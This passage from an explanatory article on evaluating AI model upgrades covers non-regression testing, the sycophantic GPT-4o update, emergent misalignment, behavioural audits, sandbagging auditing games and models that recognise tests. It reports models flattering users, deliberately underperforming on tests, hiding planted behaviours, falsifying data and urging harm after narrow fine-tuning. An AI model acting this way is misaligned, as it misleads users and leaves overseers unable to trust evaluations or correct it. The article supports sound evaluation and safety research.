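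Stricter scoring only postpones saturation. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the benchmark over six months, and the company is running a public competition in which people write new questions that current models still get wrong. This avoids asking models to design a test from scratch, which METR found they do poorly.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

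The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its own code, but its benchmark stayed the same. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) let the evaluator improve along with the agents it grades. They had noticed that long searches with a fixed evaluator stalled because, once the agents were strong enough, every candidate looked about the same. The name comes from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep evolving just to keep up with their competitors.

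The system keeps an archive of versions of itself. Each version contains agents that do tasks, evaluators that grade the work, and a meta-agent that edits the code of both. At each step the system either creates an edited copy of a version or tests an existing version on one more task. It chooses which version to copy mainly by how well each version's descendants have done, since an edit that doesn't raise the score immediately may still lead to better agents later.

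Scores would be meaningless if the evaluator could change at any moment, so the search runs in periods called epochs. Within each epoch, a single frozen evaluator grades every agent. Meanwhile, the search produces candidate evaluators to challenge it and scores them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers. The anchor is a set of real accept-or-reject decisions for evaluators that review scientific papers, and a set of human grades for Olympiad solutions for those that grade mathematical proofs.

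At the end of an epoch, the evaluator with the highest cautious score on the anchor takes over. The cautious score of an evaluator that has been right *S* times and wrong *F* times is a low percentile of Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *F*), the distribution of its plausible accuracy. At the 5th percentile, an incumbent that was right on 80 of 100 examples scores about 73% and a challenger that was right on 9 of 10 scores 64%, so the incumbent stays.

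This rule protects the search from challengers with little evidence behind them. But when both evaluators have graded the same number of examples, the rule amounts to greedy acceptance, because the one with even a single extra correct grade always has the higher bound. Iacob and colleagues prove only that if every measured score is within η of the truth, the new evaluator can be at most 2η worse than the old one on the anchor. Replacements are also rare, since each epoch can be twice as long as the one before, which limits how many can happen by luck.

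After replacing an evaluator, the system deletes every score that depended on it and keeps the rest, such as the results of running code. In a control run that kept the old scores, the new evaluator hardly changed the ranking of agents. The system regrades old work only for versions that the search returns to. If each epoch is twice as long as the one before, the total number of evaluations to redo is at most twice the search budget. If the evaluator could change after every evaluation, the extra work could grow with the square of the budget.

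Iacob and colleagues compared the system with a similar search whose evaluators stayed fixed:

| Task | Fixed evaluator | Best Red Queen agent | Who or what scored the final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (long coding tasks) | 75.0% | 82.1% | The benchmark's own tests |
| Polyglot (shorter coding tasks) | 69.9% | 71.7% | The benchmark's own tests |
| Writing scientific papers | 21.8% accepted | 40.5% accepted | Four AI reviewers |
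| Writing Olympiad proofs | 3.73 out of 7 | 4.33 out of 7 | Three AI graders |

The coding results are the most convincing, because they come from held-out tasks that neither search had seen and that ordinary tests scored. Coding already had a good evaluator, and the system added a learned code reviewer as a second opinion. Iacob and colleagues explain that running the tests takes a long session of edits and tool use, while asking the reviewer normally takes a single query. On Polyglot, the fixed version used 1.35 to 1.72 times as many tokens as the search. Of the edits the search accepted, 83% on DeepSWE and 90% on Polyglot changed code that the coder and the reviewer shared, so improving one often improved the other.

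On DeepSWE, GPT-6 Astra scored 83.0% at high reasoning effort in a standard harness. The same model nearly matched that score at low effort in the agent's improved harness. The improved harness still helped when the model reasoned for longer, with a score of 85.7% at medium effort and no higher at high effort.

The paper-writing result is harder to interpret. Acceptance reached 38.8% with about as much search as the baseline, and the last 1.7 points took roughly five times as many tokens. One of the four reviewers came from the system itself, but that reviewer doesn't account for all of the improvement. Without it, the best writer still reached 43.7%, against 25.7% for the baseline. No person read the papers, so we know only that AI reviewers preferred them, which may or may not mean that they were better science.

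Proof writing shows little sign of progress. The lead over the fixed evaluator could easily be chance, since the standard errors are about 0.4 points. A hand-designed proof-writing system scored 4.07 and earned full marks on 55.0% of problems, compared with 48.3% for the best Red Queen agent. The two had almost identical average scores when the hand-designed system's own grader was left out of the panel. The search did produce a more accurate proof grader than the fixed version, using a third of the search resources, but this had not yet led to clearly better proofs.

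The same framework can change the tasks instead of the evaluator. In one experiment, agents wrote the reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and the obstacles in its path grew larger as the search went on. The held-out task was jumping. All five searches with obstacles produced a robot that could jump, compared with three of five without them. Five searches per version is a small sample, but changing the tasks is a direct way to restore room for improvement on a test that has become too easy, if someone can specify a harder version.

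Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the anchor, which stops the evaluator from drifting, also ties it to whatever the anchor can already measure. An anchor can saturate like any other test. Once a grader agrees with 98% of the human grades, its successors have as little room to improve as the candidates in the opening example. The work in the anchor is also only as good as what people were grading when it was assembled, so a high score doesn't show that the grader can judge much better work.

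To get around this, they propose keeping the anchor as a safeguard and adding other objectives. They tried this with paper reviewers, because the baseline's reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. After each replacement, the search rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of the decisions in the anchor. The lenient reviewer agreed with somewhat more, so the anchor alone would have favoured it. The researchers could add an objective to correct this bias because they already knew about it, but they can't do the same for a flaw that nobody has noticed.

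## Regressions that an average score hides

In the running example, the candidate solved 20 more tasks than the incumbent because it gained 60 and lost 40. The 40 losses are regressions, things the incumbent did well that the candidate does worse.

How much regressions matter depends on how they are spread across skills. Suppose the tasks cover ten skills, with 100 tasks each, and the incumbent solves 80 of every 100. If the gains and losses are spread evenly, the candidate gains six tasks and loses four in each skill, so it is slightly better at all of them. But if all 40 losses are in database work and all 60 gains are elsewhere, its average score on the other nine skills rises from 80% to about 87%, while its database score drops from 80% to 40%. Someone who uses the model only for databases would see its failure rate triple, even though the candidate solves 820 of the 1,000 tasks in both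 cases.

### Negative flips

A negative flip is a task that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), an early paper on the problem in computer vision, defines the negative flip rate as the share of all tasks that are negative flips, which is 4% in the running example. Others divide by only the tasks that the old model solved, which gives 5%.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use the second definition. They measured five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights:

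| Benchmark | Change in score across the five updates | Share of the old model's correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | −0.6 to +14.2 points | 25% to 29% |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | +1.1 to +7.6 points | 29% to 47% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | +3.1 to +35.6 points | 3% to 24% |
| MATH (harder maths) | +1.8 to +32.0 points | 5% to 55% |
| HumanEval (code) | +1.2 to +18.3 points | 10% to 25% |
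| MBPP (code) | +2.2 to +15.0 points | 10% to 14% |

Qwen3 scored 2.1 points higher than Qwen2.5 on MMLU-Pro but failed 365 of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. It must therefore have correctly answered about 430 questions that Qwen2.5 had missed. The regression rates on multiple-choice questions are probably high partly because the models had to answer without reasoning first, so some of the old model's correct answers were lucky guesses.

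In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked each model the same 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times to separate real changes from luck. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3, but it was reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. Qwen3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen2.5 and was reliably better on 15.3% and reliably worse on 12.7%. The losses clustered by subject. Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse at physics, while Qwen3 improved in every subject except law. A single run per question missed 42% of the reliable changes between the Llama models, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were noise.

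A small overall gain doesn't mean that little has changed. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips in updates that improved performance less.

Updating a judge model can cause the same problem in the evaluator. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive models grade how well a passage answers a search query, then compared the grades with human ones. With the same prompt, GPT-5 Mini misgraded 28.0% of all the query-passage pairs that GPT-4o Mini had graded correctly. The equivalent figure for the update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash was only 2.3%. A more structured prompt reduced the GPT figure to 11.5%, so part of the problem was that the original prompt no longer suited the model. A pipeline that upgrades its judge should therefore check it against human grades again before using its verdicts.

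One way to limit the damage from negative flips is to keep the old model running and send it the requests that the new model seems likely to fail. Sheng and Lu tried this on three updates, sending a tenth of the requests to the old model. In one case, choosing the requests on which the new model was least confident caught 40% of the negative flips. But the old model also fails requests that the new one would have handled well, and only one of the three trials showed a clear net gain.

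### Two kinds of guard

A developer can also give a skill its own test with the power to veto a promotion. There are two ways to set up such a guard, and Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, show how differently they behave. A harm-detection guard rejects a candidate only if the test proves that it is worse. A non-inferiority guard accepts a candidate only if the test rules out a loss larger than a margin chosen in advance. If *D* is the measured change and SE its standard error, the rules are:

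- harm detection: reject if *D* + 1.96 × SE < 0;
- non-inferiority: accept if *D* − 1.96 × SE ≥ −margin.

Suppose the harm-detection guard has 400 tasks, the two models differ on 10% of them, and the candidate is truly 2 points worse. The standard error is about 1.6 points, and the guard rejects the candidate only if the measured loss exceeds 3.1 points, so the harmful candidate passes about three times in four. With only 100 tasks, it would pass 91% of the time, so a developer can improve a bad candidate's chances under this rule by testing it on fewer tasks.

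A non-inferiority guard with a 2-point margin would pass the same candidate only 2.5% of the time, because it requires a measured gain of at least 1.1 points. But it would also reject a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent about three times in four. It would need about 1,960 tasks to pass that equally good candidate 80% of the time. When there is too little evidence to tell whether a candidate is worse, the non-inferiority guard keeps the incumbent, while the harm-detection guard promotes the candidate.

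### Many guards at once

A general-purpose model has many skills to check for regressions. If a harm-detection guard uses a threshold of 1.64 standard errors instead of 1.96, it has a 5% chance of rejecting a candidate that is no worse than the incumbent. With 20 such guards and independent results, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, so the pipeline would reject most candidates that are no worse than the incumbent.

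The Bonferroni correction brings the total false-alarm rate back to about 5% by allowing each guard only 0.25%. But that makes each guard much more likely to miss a real loss. A candidate with a true loss of 2 points on one 400-task guard would pass it 94% of the time, up from 65%.

Zhang and colleagues simulated this trade-off with a candidate whose loss on one skill slightly exceeded the margin. With 512 examples per skill, harm detection released the candidate in 92.7% of trials when guarding one skill and in 99.7% when guarding 32. Non-inferiority guards released it in 2.9% and 2.6% of trials, respectively.

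Adding non-inferiority guards doesn't require a stricter error limit for each one, because a candidate has to pass all of them. If it is too weak in even one skill, that skill's guard will stop it at least 95% of the time with a 5% error limit. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, prove the same result for product changes at Spotify. They also show that a correction is needed to maintain the chance of approving a good change. If a harmless candidate has an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent guards, it has only about a 1% chance of passing them all. With the 2-point margin above, restoring the overall chance to 80% would take about 4,500 tasks per guard, or 90,000 in total.

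The stricter rule can be unusable when there are few test examples in each category. Zhang and colleagues also trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and required that accuracy on each digit fall by no more than 3 points. Further training raised average accuracy, but with only 35 to 37 test images per digit, no upgrade passed in any of the five runs. They used a very cautious statistical bound, but even a sharper one would have been based on little data.

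Spotify combines the two rules by using non-inferiority tests for a few guardrail metrics and monitoring all its success and guardrail metrics for proven deterioration. A similar division seems sensible for AI models, with non-inferiority tests for skills where a loss would be serious and monitoring for deterioration in the rest.

Testing many candidates still requires a correction for the number of tests. In another simulation by Zhang and colleagues, at least one of 100 harmful candidates, each tested at the 5% level, passed in 97.5% of trials. Margins also add up over successive promotions. If each of ten new models may lose 2 points on a skill, the last could be 20 points worse than the original, even if every guard made the right decision. Comparing each candidate with the original model as well as the incumbent would reveal the accumulated loss.

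### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A guard against regressions catches only those in what it measures. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

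OpenAI had tested several changes separately, including better use of feedback and memory, and each had looked beneficial. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change separately would not have revealed this combined effect.

The combined model did well on the usual offline evaluations, including most of those that tested behaviour. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their responses with everyone else's. But this test had the same weakness as the training. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to agreeable answers, a model trained on those ratings will probably look good in a test that counts them.

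Some expert testers who talked with the model before release said its behaviour felt "slightly off". They had not specifically identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and was researching related problems, but its release process did not test for it. The company gave its favourable measurements more weight than the testers' vague warning and released the model.

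By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its approval process so that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can block a release, even if the A/B results are good and the only evidence of a problem is a proxy measurement or a tester's judgment. The company also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release. Its decision in September 2026 to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra over the model's behavior is consistent with this policy.

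If testers have a veto, they will sometimes block a good model because of a vague sense that something is wrong. That seems acceptable for a product with as many users as ChatGPT. The policy is harder to apply in an automated loop that makes hundreds of promotions, since nobody has time to talk with every candidate.

### Emergent misalignment

Sycophancy was a known risk, but OpenAI's release tests did not check for it. Some regressions are harder to anticipate because they have no obvious connection to the training that caused them. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. As Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and called for the eradication of humanity.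 Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly much more broadly.

According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear in the original study's control experiments when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but presented as educational. Insecure code alone therefore doesn't explain the change. One theory is that the model learns something about the intent behind the examples, but researchers still disagree about the cause.

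To measure the effect, Betley and colleagues asked eight open-ended questions and had a judge model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Many later studies have used the same method, but a single rate of misaligned answers doesn't show which kinds of behaviour got worse.

Domingues and colleagues built a larger test with 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, making 104 models, and excluded test items on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no effect.

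The researchers measured how far fine-tuning moved each model from its original rate of bad behaviour (0) towards the worst possible rate (1). Averaged over behaviours and datasets, this shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost almost 7 points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost competence. Qwen3.8's resistance may be partly an artifact of the fine-tuning method, which left an important part of its unusual architecture unchanged. The researchers trained each model only once on each dataset, so it is uncertain how much the results would vary with the random seed.

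The original eight questions measured the overall size of the change well but were poor at showing which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Models trained on insecure code averaged zero on the eight questions, although discrimination had shifted by 0.18. Those trained on wrong maths answers also scored zero, but deception had shifted by 0.31. A pipeline that used only the original questions as a guard would have missed both shifts.

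Developers can't reliably predict the effect by inspecting the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that changing only the format of the data, from requests for advice to code or the reverse, significantly reduced misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the effect very sensitive to minor details. A few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but much of that recovery turned out to depend on answer length. Because the effect is so fragile, much narrow training may do no broad harm, but a proposer could also trigger it with a change that looks trivial.

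### Behavioural audits

The automated alignment researchers' pipeline checked that its models had kept their general abilities, but a fixed list of checks covers only problems that someone has thought of. An open-ended audit asks an AI investigator to find whatever is wrong with a model. The investigator tries different requests, follows up on odd answers and forms hypotheses about the model's behaviour. Petri, which Anthropic used to audit that pipeline's results, builds each conversation from a short description of a situation. A pipeline can use an audit as a regression test by running it on both the incumbent and the candidate and looking for behaviour that only the candidate shows.

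Measuring how well audits work requires models with known problems. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong or inventing citations. They also trained the models not to admit these behaviours when asked. An investigator model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model, then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. An audit succeeded if a judge model found that at least one guess matched the hidden behaviour.

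The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary chat alone. Giving it summaries of Petri conversations lowered the rate to 30.9%. The summaries helped it find models that deferred to users, in 41 of 64 audits instead of 17. But it missed other behaviours it would normally have found, because it relied too heavily on the summaries and questioned the models about a third as often. The standard Petri scenarios also focus on high-stakes sabotage, which had little to do with most of the planted behaviours.

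The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0%. It has a second model write many openings for a text, which the target then continues without the usual chat format. This can reveal things the target hides when it answers as an assistant. The tool worked mainly on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On models trained with example conversations and the stronger method for preventing confession, the average success rate across all tools was only 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

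These rates may be too pessimistic for accidental regressions, because a model that gets worse by accident has usually not been trained to hide it. The investigator reliably found behaviours that appeared in ordinary answers, including flattery, so a similar audit might well have caught the GPT-4o problem. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues caution that deliberately planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop more diffusely during training.

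Repeating an audit with the same tools helps less than the average success rate suggests, because the repeats tend to miss the same behaviours. In one group of models, ordinary chat revealed a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 audits, while two of the other tools each revealed it in 15. Varying the tools is therefore likely to help more than repeating the same audit. But comparing an incumbent with a candidate requires the same set of tools and instructions for both. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that the behaviours an automated auditor brings out can depend on the background information it receives, so a change in the auditor's instructions could look like a change in the model.

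An audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a candidate is safe, because the investigator often missed behaviours that were there. A reported problem also needs checking. The AuditBench investigator made ten guesses and needed only one to be right, but in a real audit nobody knows which guess is right, or whether any is. A developer can test each suspicion with new prompts on both models. If the problem is real, the developer can use those prompts to check every later candidate for it.

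## Finding out what a candidate can really do

An apparent regression can also come from how the evaluator ran the model. A score measures a model together with its prompts, tools, the computation it may use and any training for the task. Changing the harness, or scaffold, around a model can affect the score more than changing the model.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games run by ARC Prize. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9% in another harness, which preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations, and the run cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000. Astra still scored 96.7% in that second harness with its reasoning switched off, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

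Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which had made the same comparison, later pointed out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. When both models use that harness, Astra leads by 55 points instead of 92. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that Sol also did far better when it could keep its reasoning and condense its conversations.

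Astra was ahead of Sol either way, but mixing harnesses can also reverse a ranking. Claude Opus 5 scores about 30% in the standard harness, less than half of Astra's score. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, by the agent toolkit developers Strands Agents, reports that Opus 5 solved nearly everything in their own harness. If the two teams used comparable games, Opus 5 and Astra are practically tied when each has a good harness, and a pipeline could make either one the clear winner by choosing which harness each model gets.

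### Prompts, budgets and repeated attempts

A better prompt is the easiest form of elicitation. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) cites an average gain of 16.2 points on one benchmark from giving agents carefully prepared written procedures. Focused guides with two or three parts worked better than comprehensive documentation.

An evaluator can also let the model work for longer or try again. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured both effects at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They gave six models much larger token budgets than usual and let them submit as many answers as they liked:

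| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from resubmitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
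| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |

Both gains come from the same runs, so adding them together would count some of the improvement twice. The gains from resubmitting also include any correct submission, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Someone without an answer key wouldn't know which submission to use. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the evaluator told the model whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when it didn't.

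Which model scores higher can depend on how many attempts each gets per task. Suppose model A solves 800 of 1,000 tasks every time and never solves the others. Model B always solves 700 and has a one-in-five chance on each attempt at the remaining 300. On a single attempt, A wins by 800 to about 760. With eight attempts, B has a 1 − 0.8^8 = 83% chance of solving each of the 300 at least once, so it wins by about 950 to 800. B is the better choice if a program can pick out the successful attempt, as with code that has thorough tests, while A is better for people who have to rely on the first answer.

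Small budgets can also hide progress. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested stopped improving at smaller budgets than the newer ones, which generally kept improving. A pipeline that tests a new candidate at the budget chosen for an older incumbent could therefore miss much of the candidate's advantage. The pattern is tentative because the team used only 12 FrontierMath problems, but it supports their advice to report scores over a range of budgets and compare models at the same budgets.

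### Scaffolds and fine-tuning

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on assistant tasks that involve web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold was a simple loop of thinking and acting, one divided the work among a planner, a worker and a reviewer, and one wrote a complete plan before starting. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 points between scaffolds, excluding runs spoiled by a software fault. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. For GPT-5.5, the gap was only 6 points.

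Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but Opus, the strongest Anthropic model in the study, had the largest gap between scaffolds on the harder tasks. The scaffold with a planner, worker and reviewer beat the simple loop for the Anthropic models but not for Google's or OpenAI's. The simple loop had a different web-browsing tool, which may explain part of its disadvantage. Even so, a scaffold that suits the incumbent may not suit a candidate from another family.

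Different scaffolds also lead the same model to solve different tasks. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five coding agents that all ran GPT-4o on the same 300 software issues. The best agent solved 147 issues and at least one agent solved 184, but only 52 were solved by all five. Luck may explain some of the 37 issues that only the other agents solved, since five attempts with one scaffold would also have solved more issues than one attempt.

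Large differences between models seem more likely than small ones to persist when the scaffold changes. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tested models before the later stages of training, with eight attempts per task. Strong models tended to stay strong across scaffolds and benchmarks, but the exact rankings changed. A 2-point lead like the one in the running example could easily depend on the scaffold.

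Unequal tuning can affect published comparisons too. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study and less on the others. Some of the difference in horizons between the models may therefore come from tuning. METR treats its published horizons as reasonable lower bounds on what the models can do.

Fine-tuning goes further than a scaffold because it changes the model's weights. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), training on one solved example raised an ordinary small model's score on a set of reasoning questions by 10 points. One example can hardly teach a model to reason, so it probably brought out an ability the model already had. But fine-tuning can raise a score without revealing any general ability. On a test of noughts and crosses, one example gave most models a near-perfect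 score because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves in the example.

### Comparing models with equal effort

Suppose the scores of 800 and 820 in the running example come from scaffolds tuned separately for the incumbent and for candidate A. There is also a weaker candidate, B:

| Setting | Incumbent | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
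| Incumbent's scaffold, normal budget | 800 | 780 | 790 |
| Scaffold retuned for each model, normal budget | 800 | 820 | 790 |
| Scaffold retuned for each model, triple budget | 830 | 850 | 820 |

A pipeline that runs every candidate in the incumbent's scaffold will reject A, the best of the three models. If B's proposer triples the token budget and the pipeline compares the result with the incumbent's old score of 800, it will wrongly promote B. More test tasks wouldn't prevent either mistake, because they would only make the same unfair comparison more precise.

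What counts as fair depends on what the pipeline is choosing. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends a fixed or matched scaffold for comparing models, because tuning one for each candidate turns the test into a comparison of whole agent systems. A fixed scaffold is the right choice if users will run the new model in their existing software. If the developer will deploy the model with its own scaffold, the whole system is what matters, and a fair comparison would work like this:

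1. Give both models the same tools, the same number of attempts, the same feedback and the same limit on tokens or cost per task.
2. Start both from the incumbent's current scaffold, then spend the same number of trials and hours improving it for each model. If the candidate gets fine-tuning for the task, give the incumbent the same training.
3. Do all of this tuning on development tasks, then freeze both systems.
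4. Score both on held-out tasks, at more than one budget if possible.

The incumbent needs retuning as well, or extra tuning of the candidate could be mistaken for a better model. Tuning needs separate development tasks because trying many scaffolds on the test tasks would produce a high score by luck, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. Even with equal tuning, the incumbent keeps some advantage, since developers may have spent months on its scaffold before the comparison. If the candidate is still improving quickly when the tuning budget runs out, it makes sense to extend the budget for both models.

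To certify that a candidate can't do something dangerous, such as break into a well-defended network, the evaluator needs to put in as much effort as a determined and well-funded user might. Equal effort isn't enough, because an attacker won't stop at the developer's token budget.

### The auditing game

A model can fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the evaluator gave it a poor prompt, too few tokens or an awkward tool. It may also be sandbagging, which means failing on purpose, and the score can look the same in each case. Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* describes test scenarios in which GPT-5 sandbagged to avoid having its capabilities removed. The risk is greatest on tests where a high score leads to restrictions, such as tests of hacking ability.

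Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran a game to test whether auditors could recognise sandbagging. A red team prepared five models, two of which, Cedar and Oak, it had trained to perform like a weaker model under test conditions while keeping their full ability. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, and Oak only on cybersecurity challenges. The other three models were benign, but two of them had harmless quirks intended to mislead the auditors, such as switching languages while reasoning.

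The blue team didn't know how the red team had made the models, and for the first 160 person-hours it wasn't allowed to train them. It read records of the models' work, tried many prompts and examined the models' internal activations. It classified only Oak correctly. It was over 90% confident that each of the benign models was sandbagging, and concluded that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. The rules of the game probably encouraged the team to overstate its confidence.

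Reading the transcripts failed because Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weaker model. Prompting was no more reliable, since some prompts, even irrelevant ones, improved the benign models more than they improved Cedar. Cedar's activations did point to deception, but the team didn't trust this evidence enough to act on it, because the harmless quirks had set off similar signals in a benign model.

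The blue team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. For each test, it chose a problem that the model struggled with and trained the model on one correct solution from a stronger Claude model. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team correctly identified it and also cleared one of the benign models. But the team ran out of time to train Oak on the cybersecurity challenges, and training on other tasks had no effect there, so it wrongly lowered its suspicion of Oak. It ended with two correct verdicts out of five.

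After the game, the researchers found that training on one correct demonstration would have exposed Oak too. The training raised Oak's score on the cybersecurity challenges by about 35 points, although Oak had been holding back only about 13. Training on a demonstration from the relevant test therefore restored both sandbaggers' full performance on every task where they had underperformed.

A large gain doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. One benign model improved by 10 points on a set of hard science questions, which kept the blue team suspicious of it. The team had trained each model for many passes over the demonstration and kept the version with the highest test score, so luck may have inflated some of these gains.

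AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* concludes that removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it. A pipeline that only needs to choose the better model can therefore train the incumbent and the candidate on the same demonstrations before comparing them, without checking whether either was sandbagging. Detection still matters for a certificate, because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways.

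Two sandbagging models made from the same base model can't show how often the method works. The red team also built the underperformance in directly. A model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals may be harder to restore to full performance, but it may also be easier to catch if it has to reason about when to hold back.

### When nobody can supply a correct demonstration

The blue team could get correct solutions because a stronger model was available. An evaluator weaker than the candidate may have none to give it. In the running example, 300 of the 1,000 tasks are to write research plans. If the candidate writes mediocre plans, the evaluator can't show it a much better one and see whether its work improves. Training the candidate on the evaluator's plans could just teach it to write plans of the same quality as the evaluator's.

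Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but it needs a judge that can recognise good work. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model could defeat this training by never producing good work during it, leaving nothing to reward. Another option is to train the model on tasks with known answers and hope that the effect carries over to tasks without them. This worked for Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, but not for Oak.

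Imperfect demonstrations may still help. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* reports that training on demonstrations from a weaker model, followed by reinforcement learning, restored the performance of models trained to sandbag, but only if the models couldn't tell training from deployment.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real use may look safer than it is. Suppose the current model and a candidate to replace it both misbehave in 5% of the situations they don't recognise as tests, and never in those they do recognise. If the current model recognises 20% of the tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.8 × 5%, or 4%. If the candidate recognises 60%, its measured rate is 2%. The candidate looks twice as safe, although it behaves no better in real use.

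Recent models recognise tests often enough for this to matter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research found written signs that Astra suspected it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, the figure for Astra was 50.6%. In one scenario, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because Astra recognised tests so often and the testing period was short.

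Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. To check whether it did for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed internal activations associated with artificial or suspicious situations. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that misaligned behaviour increased in some cases, but the model remained at least as well aligned as its predecessors. Recognition therefore seems to explain only part of its improved alignment. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, describes a similar experiment on the later Claude Mythos Preview, in which suppression made the model more willing to help with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking.

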